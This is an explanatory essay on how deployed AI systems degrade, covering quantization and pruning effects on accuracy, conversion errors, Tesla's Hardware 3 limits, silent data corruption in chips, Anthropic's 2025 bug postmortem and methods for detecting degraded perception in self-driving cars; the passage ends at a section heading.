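Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one on a set of examples. If few of those examples show flooded roads, the small model may not learn to handle floods as well as the large one does, even when the two models agree almost perfectly on ordinary traffic.

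Lowering the input resolution predictably reduces computation, but it also shortens detection range. Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, so a car 90 m away that covered about 100 pixels now covers about 25. If a detector needs 100 pixels to recognise a car, its range falls from 90 m to 45 m. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s needs 75 m to brake, so it could no longer stop in time for a stationary car first detected at 45 m.

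### What average accuracy hides

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared populations of 30 image classifiers at each level of compression. They counted the kinds of object, out of 1,000, for which accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average:

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Kinds of object affected |
|---|---|---|
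| None | 76.7% | – |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit integers only | 76.5% | 119 |
| Half the weights removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 90% of the weights removed | 72.6% | 637 |

At the study's 5% threshold, about 50 kinds of object would appear affected by chance alone. The 16-bit result is therefore close to no effect, but pruning did real damage. The damage was uneven, with a few kinds of object losing a lot of accuracy and others gaining a little.

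The images whose usual answer changed after pruning were difficult even for uncompressed networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. Reviewers judged that 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two species of crab, compared with 9% of other images. But they also found that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the changed answers were for images without a clear right answer. Pruning also made networks more sensitive to noise. With 90% of its weights removed, a network was 40% less accurate under one kind of noise than an unpruned network given the same images.

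Quantization can change many of a model's answers even when accuracy barely changes. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted a ResNet-50 classifier to 8 bits with a standard tool and compared the two versions' answers on 7,854 images. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 points, but 4.07% of the answers changed. The conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, and in about 100 other cases it replaced one wrong answer with another. Two conversions that used different calibration images gave different answers on 3.44% of the images.

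Most of the changes affected near-ties. In one typical case, the original model gave "golden retriever" 14% and "cocker spaniel" 12%, and an 8-bit version reversed the order. For a car, the equivalent would be a distant, dark vehicle whose score is just above the detection threshold.

Networks designed to be small did much worse. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet lost between 3 and 84 points of accuracy at 8 bits, depending on the tool. They may have less spare capacity. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025), which studied larger models, found that those robust to the random removal of weights were also robust to quantization.

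For robots, the evidence is better than for most systems, because Bukhari and colleagues ran each compressed policy and its original on the same simulated tasks. They used the standard LIBERO tasks and the version with changed cameras, lighting and other conditions described earlier. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points:

| Policy | Compression | Standard tasks | Changed conditions |
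|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Rounding to 8 bits | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| π0.5 | Rounding to 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 | Rounding to 3 bits | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Rounding to 4 bits | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA, 4 bits | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Rounding to 4 bits | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | ActQuant, 4 bits | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| UniVLA | Rounding to 4 bits | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Plain rounding to 8 bits did not measurably harm any of the policies, and rounding to 4 bits harmed only UniVLA, though the tests could have missed a loss of up to about 2.5 points. QuantVLA and ActQuant, two methods designed for robot policies, did worse than plain rounding. Their losses were barely noticeable in the standard tasks but grew as conditions became harder. At the highest difficulty, QuantVLA reduced GR00T's success rate from 56.2% to 43.8%.

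Small tests can miss such losses. QuantVLA reported a gain of 1.5 points in a test of 200 attempts, but with so few attempts only differences above 9.4 points are reliable.

Pruned robot policies show a similar pattern. In *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a version cut to 61% of the original size lost 0.6 points on average under changed conditions. Versions cut to just under half lost 7 to 13 points, and one cut to a quarter lost 23.

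Quantization can also make a model more robust. Bouguerra and colleagues tested 16 quantization methods on ten models that match images with text. Among 8-bit versions that lost less than 2% of their normal accuracy, accuracy on noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted images rose by an average of 8.9% relative to the original models. Rounding seems to suppress fine detail inside the model, which then relies more on overall shape. The same effect slightly reduced accuracy on drawings and unusual photographs, where fine detail helps.

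Quantization also made the models rely more on misleading backgrounds. With a simple quantization method, the relative gap in accuracy between animals in familiar and unfamiliar settings grew by 2.6 points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. A quantized model might therefore pass a test with artificial noise but still be worse at recognising an animal in an unfamiliar setting, such as a cow on a motorway.

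### Errors in the transfer

A model's answers can also change when engineers convert it to run on a device, even if they don't deliberately compress it. The converter translates the model into a format that the device's software, called a runtime, can execute. All 34 of Rane's conversions that strictly kept 32-bit arithmetic gave the same answers as the originals. However, one tool uses faster, less precise arithmetic by default, and it changed nine of MobileNetV3's answers.

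Lower precision can also cause abrupt failures. The usual 16-bit format cannot hold numbers above 65,504. In one of the 4-bit versions of π0.5, a single camera image produced a value above this limit and crashed the program. Average errors on recorded images did not reveal this problem beforehand. Michelson and colleagues had a similar problem with a language model whose first 4-bit version produced only undefined results ("not a number"). Converting the model again from a 16-bit format with a wider range worked.

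Some chips do not support every operation a model uses. On Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, unsupported operations run on the general-purpose processor, which makes the model slower and may cause it to fail, according to *Transformer Redesign for Late Fusion of Audio-Text Features on Ultra-Low-Power Edge Hardware* (2025). Engineers can replace an unsupported operation with a supported one meant to be equivalent, but then they have to check that it is.

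Michelson and colleagues tried to move four models that choose a drone's next action from a desktop computer to a board small enough for a drone. The obstacles included unsupported operations, numerical drift and limits on the size of a single block of memory. Only the model with the highest desktop score, 77.65%, got as far as answering questions on the board, and its probabilities did not match the original's in the first check.

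Two language models ran from identical files on a desktop and the target device. The same model did better on both, but some individual answers differed. A desktop test is therefore useful for choosing candidate models, but it cannot replace a test on the device.

Errors in preparing the input are easy to overlook, because the model itself may be intact. A converter may change the order in which the model expects an image's rows, columns and colours, and *AIPC* notes that the original preparation code then no longer works. If a program swaps red and blue, for instance, brake lights reach the model as blue lights.

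Outputs can go wrong in the same way. Rane points out that some 8-bit models return whole-number codes instead of ordinary values. Depending on the scale, a probability of 50% may be returned as 0, and a program that does not convert the code will treat it as a probability of zero. The program may misread every output this way without reporting an error.

When Bukhari and colleagues ran an unquantized π0.5 file with different software, it scored about the same on standard tasks but succeeded 3.7 points less often under changed conditions. They tentatively attributed the gap to differences in random numbers and image preparation.

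The basic check is to give the original and converted models the same inputs and compare their outputs. *AIPC* (2026) recommends automating this to catch outputs that are all zero, undefined or in the wrong order. Rane used the 200 training inputs on which the original model came closest to a tie. On these inputs, at least one answer changed in each of the 46 conversions that altered 0.5% or more of the answers on the full test, while a random set of 200 inputs showed no change for some of them. The tests ran on desktop and server hardware, so phone chips may behave differently.

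### Tesla's Hardware 3

Tesla announced in 2016 that all its cars had the equipment they needed to drive themselves, according to Phonandroid's *Des propriétaires de Tesla accusent cette mise à jour de faire griller* (2026). Between 2019 and 2023 it sold 3 to 4 million cars with the Hardware 3 computer. Stumpf, in *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers*, reports that this computer has half the memory of its successor, Hardware 4, and about an eighth of the memory bandwidth. A model limited by bandwidth would therefore take about eight times as long to run on Hardware 3. Reducing its weights from 16 bits to 4 would make it four times faster, but it would still take about twice as long as the 16-bit version on Hardware 4.

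For more than a year, Tesla cars with Hardware 3 stayed on version 12.6 of Full Self-Driving while newer cars received later versions. In summer 2026, the Hardware 3 cars received V14 Lite, a reduced version of the newer model that fits into 8 GB of memory, according to MotorBox's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite, primi problemi per Hardware 3 dopo l'aggiornamento* (2026).

The reduced version lacks at least one safety function. On Hardware 4, the car can steer around an obstacle on a highway when braking alone may not prevent a frontal collision. That could help in the running example if the car detects the stopped vehicle too late to brake. Teslarati (2026) reports that Hardware 3 cars do not get this function. The likely reason is the older computer's limits, though Tesla may also have chosen not to adapt the function.

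Soon after the wide release of V14 Lite on 21 July, some owners reported that their computers were overheating, in one case at 102 °C. Above 90 °C, the system switches off Full Self-Driving until the computer cools. A few owners said they needed a new computer.

The update may not have caused these problems. DonanımHaber's *Tesla'da güncelleme krizi* notes that the same temperature warning had appeared for years, often because of low coolant, trapped air or a blocked radiator. Many other owners had no trouble. MotorBox considers the timing hard to explain as coincidence, but late July and August are hot in much of the United States, and owners who had read about overheating were more likely to look for it. A more demanding AI model could plausibly overload a weak cooling system. To test this, Tesla would have to compare similar cars with and without the update in the same weather. It has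 not confirmed a link and did not answer Stumpf's request for comment.

Elon Musk has said that Tesla's Hardware 3 computer "simply does not have the capability" for driving without supervision. He has also spoken of "micro factories" to upgrade customers' cars, but it is unclear when they would open or how many cars they would serve. Some owners have taken legal action.

### Hardware that outlives its models

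A car may stay on the road for 15 years, while its maker may replace the driving model several times a year. The maker can leave an old model in place, but the model's training data will resemble current roads less and less. Upgrading the hardware in existing cars avoids this, but the cost grows with every car sold. A company that owns its fleet can retire old vehicles gradually, but one that has sold millions of cars has to persuade customers to bring them in and decide who pays for the upgrade.

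A reduced model needs less computing power, but it also needs its own tests. Phonandroid mentions that version 14.3.4 of Full Self-Driving was meant to correct how Tesla's cars behave around school buses. Engineers have to check a correction that works in the full model again in the reduced one, because compression can change the close decisions that the correction was meant to settle. Crash statistics that combine the two models could hide a difference between them.

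Makers can postpone the problem by installing more memory and computing power than the first model needs, but it is hard to know how much will be enough. Tesla already plans to double the memory in a revised Hardware 4, so today's newer cars may eventually need a reduced model as well.

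## Hardware faults in training and operation

A computer with enough memory and speed to run its model can still make calculation errors. In ordinary software, a wrong number often causes a crash or an absurd result that somebody notices. In a neural network, it more often leads to a different but still plausible answer, much as glare in a camera image can be classified as empty road.

### Random, systematic and common-cause failures

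Steimers and Schneider, in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, divide hardware failures into random, systematic and common-cause failures. Random failures affect single parts at unpredictable times, such as when a conductor breaks, a clock drifts, or an input sticks at one value. They also include soft errors, in which radiation or electrical interference changes a stored bit without damaging the chip. The error lasts until something overwrites the bit.

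Systematic failures come from the design and include the conversion errors described earlier. Parallel chips add timing errors such as race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Attaching a debugging tool changes the timing and can make these errors vanish, in which case programmers call them heisenbugs.

A common-cause failure disables several components at once. Steimers and Schneider point out that a model's power draw can vary with its data. A demanding scene might therefore lower the voltage of two processors that share a power supply. If the processors are meant to check each other, that check might fail too.

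AI hardware suffers from the same kinds of fault as other hardware, but AI models need far more arithmetic and data movement, which gives a fault more chances to matter. Suppose a chip makes one undetected error in 10²⁰ operations. A control program that performs a million operations per second would make an error about once in 3 million years, while a model that performs 100 trillion per second would make one every 12 days. (Real errors are much less evenly spread, because a few defective chips produce most of them.)

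A fault in a car's computer affects one car, whereas a fault during training can end up in every copy of the model.

### What one flipped bit does

The usual 32-bit number has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, as *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) explains in a study of fault tolerance in satellite software. Its value is

(−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/2²³)

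where S is the sign, E the exponent and F the fraction, each read as a whole number. For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and F is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by only 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Other formats behave differently. In this table, the 8-bit integers cover the range from −4 to 4:

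| Format of the number 0.5 | After flipping the top exponent bit | After flipping the lowest bit |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.50000006 |
| bfloat16 (8 exponent bits) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.504 |
| Usual 16-bit (5 exponent bits) | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| 8-bit integer | −3.5 (top bit, no exponent) | 0.53 |

An 8-bit integer cannot leave its range, so flipping one bit changes this weight by at most about 4. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) argues that this scaling stops one flipped bit from dominating a layer's output. But if 128 weights share a 16-bit scale, flipping the scale's top exponent bit makes all of them 65,536 times too large.

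The damage also depends on the number's original value. In the 32-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit makes a number below 1 enormous, turns a number between 1 and 2 into infinity or an undefined value, and shrinks a number of 2 or more almost to zero. *TreeFI* (2026) flipped bits in one layer of a small image network, with 65,536 trials for each of two bit positions. Flipping the same bit position left the network's accuracy at very different levels, depending on the original value.

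### Testing whether neural networks tolerate faults

Steimers and Schneider cite reports that redundancy inside neural networks suppresses the effect of soft errors, but they consider the amount of suppression hard to predict. Floating-point arithmetic partly supports these reports, since 72% of random bit flips in a 32-bit weight hit one of its 23 fraction bits and change its value by at most half. Each output is also usually a sum over many weights, which limits the effect of a small change in one of them.

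Large models offset this tolerance by having so many bits. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) assumes that each bit flips with the same small probability r. The chance that at least one of n particular bits flips is then

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n

A model with 7 billion weights in the 32-bit format has 7 billion top exponent bits, one per weight. If the chance r that any given bit flips is 1 in 10 billion, about 22 of the model's bits flip on average, and the chance that at least one of them is a top exponent bit is about 50%.

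Researchers measure fault tolerance directly by deliberately changing numbers in a working model and observing its outputs, a method called fault injection. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) summarises earlier work in which single flips in the most significant bits of the weights could make a network's output nearly random. Many experiments concentrate on such bits to save time. The experiments in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) mostly flipped only the sign and exponent bits, which make up 9 of the 32 bits in each number. If 10% of runs in such a test show damage, and flips in the other 23 bits, which store the fraction, do no harm, then flips spread evenly across all 32 bits would cause damage in about 2.8% of runs.

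The effect of a fault also depends on which layer it hits. In *The Weight of a Bit*, faults in the first or last parts of an 8-bit network's weights substantially reduced accuracy, while faults in the middle barely affected it. The middle is largely one layer with about 103 million weights, each of which contributes little. *Fault Injection in Native Logic-in-Memory Computation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2023) found that convolutional layers were more sensitive to flipped bits than dense ones, probably because a convolutional layer applies the same weight at every position in the image. Those networks had weights with only two possible values, so the result may not carry over to ordinary networks.

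Number formats are harder to compare. *MPGemmFI* (2023) flipped one, two or four bits in the products inside matrix multiplications, and expected the largest errors in bfloat16 because a large share of its bits are exponent bits. The table above supports this only if every bit is equally likely to flip.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates, fixed single signals at 0 or 1 to imitate permanent defects, and ran 63 small programs. About 25,000 of the simulations produced wrong results with no error reported. Of 600 million wrong values, 50.7% were zeros, 48.3% were other finite numbers and only 1.0% were infinite or undefined. Fewer than 40% of the values with flipped bits had just one flipped bit, and exponent bits flipped least often.

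The jump from 0.5 to 10³⁸ is therefore a poor model of this kind of defect. An extra zero usually harms a sum much less than a huge value does, but these defects produced many zeros. Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks. Even a network that can handle one wrong weight in a million may fail when half a layer is zeroed. These results cover only permanent defects, and a neutron that hits a memory cell can still flip a single top exponent bit.

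In a car, how long an error lasts also matters. A wrong intermediate value affects only one image, because the computer starts afresh with the next one 100 ms later, but a wrong weight stays in memory and affects every image until the computer reloads the model. A wrong weight can therefore keep the computer from detecting a stopped vehicle during the car's whole approach, as glare can. Attackers can also cause such faults, for example by aiming a laser or an electromagnetic pulse at the chip.

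### Silent data corruption

Some hardware faults do not affect the result, some are corrected by the hardware, and others cause a crash or an error message. The remaining faults cause silent data corruption, in which the hardware returns a wrong result without signaling an error.

Google and Meta drew attention to silent data corruption in 2021. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google described processor cores that occasionally miscalculated, with a few such cores per several thousand machines. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) drew on experience with hundreds of thousands of machines. In one case, a faulty processor caused rows to go missing from a database. Meta warned that such a problem can take months to debug.

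Later measurements cover the accelerators that run AI models. Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors, and attributes this to denser silicon. Meta gives no time period for the rate, so it is best read as the share of devices that are defective. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) measured how often accelerators known to be defective produced wrong outputs during training. The median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 45 days.

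Together, these figures imply one wrong output per 1.1 million device-hours across a whole fleet. Two reports from real training runs allow a comparison. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok:

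| Basis | Device-hours per event | Time between events with 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from defect and error rates | 1.1 million | 4.5 days |
| ByteDance, confirmed incidents | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| Llama 3, interruptions | 3.5 million | 14 days |

The three rates agree within a factor of about three, even though they measure different things. The lowest includes only interruptions, so it leaves out unnoticed corruption. Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini is also consistent with them, though it is given without the number of chips.

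Cars use different chips and run them less intensively, so the same rate may not apply. If it did apply, 3 million cars driven 400 hours a year would have about 600 such events annually. Most would probably corrupt only one image, but a defective chip keeps producing errors.

### Corrupted training runs

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared language model training on 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests with the same calculations on healthy machines. The software ensured that healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

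In the worst case, the difference in the gradient (the direction and size of the next change to the weights) was 5.1% of the correct gradient. When the team trained models from scratch, the weights drifted away from the correct ones, but the loss, which measures a model's error on its training examples, looked the same as on a healthy machine.

Drift can be harmless, because many sets of weights can work equally well. After further training on question-answering tasks, most models from faulty machines were about as accurate as those from healthy ones, and their answers differed no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. But one faulty machine produced a model that scored 0% on a task where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. The failed model's loss had jumped too near the end of training for it to recover. The same machine produced a normal model on another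 task.

A score of zero is easy to notice but harder to trace to a faulty chip. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and reports that engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug first. In one case, a GPU miscounted some data, and the program crashed later at a line of code that was correct. In another, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped at different steps in at least six runs and stayed normal in others.

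Some of the defective GPUs failed only with certain operations, number formats or ranges of values. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the training work that had exposed each fault, the share of wrong results ranged from one in 100 million to 100%. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts looked normal. Adding detailed monitoring made two of the GPUs fail less often.

Testing new chips is not enough either. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after around a year of use. Tests also miss many faulty chips. Lei and colleagues estimate that the usual offline diagnostic tools catch about 70% of faulty GPUs, while Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic tests catch less than 40%. Both teams include ByteDance staff, so the gap probably reflects different tests or different sets of GPUs.

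### The errors in Claude's answers in 2025

Users can experience a software error in much the same way as a hardware fault. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping bugs, none of which was a broken chip:

| Cause | Effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
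| Requests sent to servers set up for very long texts | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug on TPUs | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

All three were systematic failures in Steimers and Schneider's terms, though the hardware contributed to the compiler bug. The model calculated next-word probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because TPUs run them faster that way. Different steps could then give different results for which word was most probable, and that word was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast,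 approximate search for the most probable words. The search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain settings.

The routing bug began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users had many messages misrouted because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later.

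The errors were hard to notice partly because they were rare. If 0.8% of the answers in a 500-question test are affected, only four can change, which is less than the ordinary variation between tests. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, so Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users saw. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The compiler bug's behavior also depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on.

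This account comes from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can check most of it. Anthropic admits that its evaluations were inadequate, which makes the account more credible. The company replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient, and promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

### Error-correcting memory and range checks

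Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data, typically 8 for every 64, which let it correct any single flipped bit in the group and detect any two. It typically cannot correct several flipped bits at once, as *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* notes.

The main limit of error-correcting memory is that it protects stored data but not arithmetic. If a processor multiplies two numbers wrongly, the memory calculates valid check bits for the wrong product and stores it. Amazon's study *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics* adds that error correction and similar checks do not cover every part of an accelerator. This explains how Zheng and colleagues could find defective GPUs with normal memory-error counts.

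A range check compares the values inside a model with the largest and smallest ones recorded during normal operation. If a flipped bit turns 0.5 into 10³⁸, the check can replace it with zero or the nearest permitted value. This takes only a comparison or two per value. However, the check misses wrong values that fall inside the range, including the zeros that made up half of the errors in the simulations by Tung and colleagues. A check for only infinite and undefined values would have caught about 1% of the errors. Ranges also have to allow for unusual inputs such as glare.

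Software can also monitor training for sudden changes. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults into models with up to 1.3 billion weights and found that repeating the latest training step after an alarm could limit the damage. This should often work even on a permanently defective chip, because many such chips fail only occasionally, but operators still have to remove the chip.

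*TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector of this general kind on two small language models. The detector caught 71% of the injected faults in one model and 63% in the other, but just over 40% of faults that corrupted only ten values. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps. At ten seconds per training step, that is about five false alarms a day, each of which requires repeating one step.

### Checksums and duplicated computation

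Most of the arithmetic in a large model is matrix multiplication, which software can check cheaply. To check C = AB, it adds up each row of C and compares the sums with A multiplied by the row sums of B:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them also gives 41 and 93. If a fault changes the 50 to 18, the second row adds up to 61 and the check fails. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check needs about 1/4,096 as many multiplications as the product itself, plus some additions.

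Rounding in bfloat16 makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so Ma and colleagues could not reliably detect corruption by comparing them. Lei and colleagues improved the method by adding up the 32-bit results before the chip rounds them. When the sums differ by a suspicious amount, their system repeats part of the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the two results differ. Training often calculates the same values twice to save memory, so the system also compares these results, which should match exactly.

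The system slowed training by 0.86%. It kept the slowdown small partly by checking only a sample of some operations. Other methods later found one corruption that it had missed, although nobody knows how many escaped every method.

Running a calculation more than once and comparing the results can check any deterministic calculation, not only matrix products. According to Tung and colleagues, comparing two copies takes twice the normal amount of computation, and correcting errors by a majority vote among three copies takes three times the normal amount. The copies should run on different chips, because a chip with a permanent defect can give the same wrong answer twice. Even then, a common cause can make both copies wrong.

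ByteDance reduces this cost by duplicating work only after something suspicious happens. The system that Zheng and colleagues describe splits the GPUs into two halves, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of their results. Finer comparisons find more but take much longer:

| Where the system compares results | Coverage | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange data | 5.65% | 4.3% |
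| After each layer | 22.6% | 36.6% |
| After each operation | 73.8% | 683.9% |

The system therefore starts with coarse comparisons to find the suspect group, lets training resume without it, and then examines that group in detail. It has dealt with 40 incidents, and training typically resumes within an hour. The method requires healthy GPUs to give exactly the same results every time, which reduced speed by less than 0.01%.

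Companies can also test machines that are already in service. Meta (2022) reported that short tests run alongside normal work found 70% of the faults that longer tests found during maintenance, and did so within 15 days instead of about six months. Only the longer tests found the other 30%.

A self-driving car cannot stop for hours of tests or repeat the last minute of driving. To catch faults while driving, its maker could install a second computer that runs the whole driving model, which roughly doubles the cost, power and heat of computing. Duplicating only the small program that turns detected objects into brake commands would be cheaper. But if a fault in the driving model removes a stopped vehicle ahead from the list of objects, both copies of the small program will receive the same wrong list, and neither will brake for the vehicle.

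## Detecting degraded performance and falling back safely

A car that detects glare in its camera image can respond safely even though it cannot recover what the glare has hidden. Degradation detection is monitoring that tells a system its own sensing or performance has become inadequate. Software checks the sensor's data, scores how unfamiliar they are, estimates how uncertain the model is and compares the conditions with the operational design domain. The system then carries on, warns someone, slows down, hands control to a person or stops. (Separate checks, such as the checksums described earlier, look for errors in the chips.)

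### Checking the sensor

The simplest checks need no AI. Software can confirm that images arrive on time, measure their sharpness and count saturated pixels. It has to count them within small regions of the image, because the stopped vehicle in the running example covers only about 100 pixels at 90 m, less than 0.01% of a 1,280 × 960 image. A patch of glare just big enough to hide the vehicle barely changes the average brightness of the whole image, but it fills the small region that shows the lane ahead.

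Measuring how far the sensor can currently detect things is more useful still. If a camera normally detects road signs at 100 m but does not detect a mapped sign until 50 m, its range has halved. This method works only where there are mapped signs, and it gives only an upper limit on the range for objects that are harder to detect, such as dark cars. A second sensor can also reveal a problem, for instance when lidar picks up an echo from a place where the camera reports an empty road.

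### Scoring unfamiliarity and uncertainty

A sharp, well-exposed image can still show something the model never met in training. To detect this, many methods use the features that the model computes from the image. They record the average μ of these features over the training images and the way they vary together, Σ. The unfamiliarity of a new image with features f is then

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

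which is called the squared Mahalanobis distance. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If a feature averages 110 with a standard deviation of 20, an image with a value of 180 scores 3.5.

An unfamiliar image can be harmless, such as one of a lorry in an unusual colour that the model still recognises as a lorry. A familiar one can be useless, because white patches of glare may be common in the training data. Developers therefore also try to estimate the model's uncertainty about its answer. One method is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. If network m gives a vehicle the probability p_m, and p̄ is the average over M networks, their disagreement is

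I = H(p̄) − (H(p_1) + … + H(p_M)) / M

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. If one network gives a vehicle 90% and another gives it 10%, the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both give 50%, it is zero, although neither network knows the answer. Developers who want to catch both cases have to look at H(p̄) as well.

Neither number helps with the white patches of glare described earlier, because separately trained networks will all learn to answer "empty road" confidently. A crude count of saturated pixels can therefore be more useful than a sophisticated score.

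### How the scores perform under real shifts

In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared several ways of estimating uncertainty and found that all of them got worse as the team shifted the test data further from the training data. Groups of separately trained networks stayed the most reliable, while a popular method of correcting a model's confidence on ordinary data did poorly on shifted data.

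Paul Jaeger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such scores could identify a classifier's mistakes. Their data included realistic shifts, such as photographs of wild animals from new camera locations and tissue slides from new hospitals. The model's own softmax probability, the oldest and simplest method, performed best overall. This is discouraging because softmax often assigns high probability to wrong answers.

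Unfamiliarity scores work well on unfamiliar images that are very different from the training images, but much less well on similar ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%. In the 2023 edition of OpenOOD, a benchmark for this task, the best methods that could be added to an existing ImageNet classifier reached about 96% on very different images and 78% on similar ones.

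Detectors with those AUROCs can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, and engineers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images. A detector with an AUROC of 96% would then raise false alarms on 20% of familiar images, and one with an AUROC of 78% would do so on 71%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 2% would require an AUROC of 99.6%.

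Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that part of the problem is conceptual. Most of these methods use the features or outputs of a model trained to tell known classes apart. That training does not require the model to keep information that would reveal a new kind of object, so the new object may end up with features similar to those of known ones. An image halfway between two known classes also produces an uncertain answer without being unfamiliar. On this view, bigger models and more data will not fix the problem by themselves.

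The objection matters less if the monitor only has to predict the model's errors. If a car brakes for a lorry, it doesn't also need to detect that the lorry is an unfamiliar colour. But the newest evidence on predicting errors is also discouraging, at least for models that answer in words. In the glare test by Mammen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B became much less accurate but apparently no less confident.

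### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good detector raises many false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Let π be the share of the time in which visibility is degraded, s the share of degraded periods that the detector catches and f the share of clear periods in which it raises a false alarm. The share of alerts that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose visibility is degraded in 1% of minutes, and the detector catches 95% of these with 2% false alarms. In 10,000 minutes, it raises 95 real alerts and 198 false ones, so about one alert in three is real. Some changes to the detector help much more than others:

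| Degraded | Caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| 1% | 99% | 2% | 33% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.04% | 96% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth changes the result a lot, while catching more of the real cases barely changes it. The last row assumes two detectors like the one in the first row, with independent errors, and an alert only when both agree. In practice, two detectors that use the same camera will share many of their errors.

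The unit of a false alarm rate matters as well. A rate of 2% per minute means about one false alarm an hour, while 2% per image, at ten images per second, means about 700. Developers can require five positive images in a row before raising an alarm, which removes brief false alarms but adds about half a second of delay. It doesn't remove lasting ones, such as those caused by a white lorry filling much of the view.

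How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how the system responds to them. Slowing down slightly for no reason once an hour is a nuisance, but stopping on a motorway that often would be dangerous. If the system warns the driver instead, and two out of three warnings are false, the driver may start to ignore the correct ones too.

### Operating limits and speed

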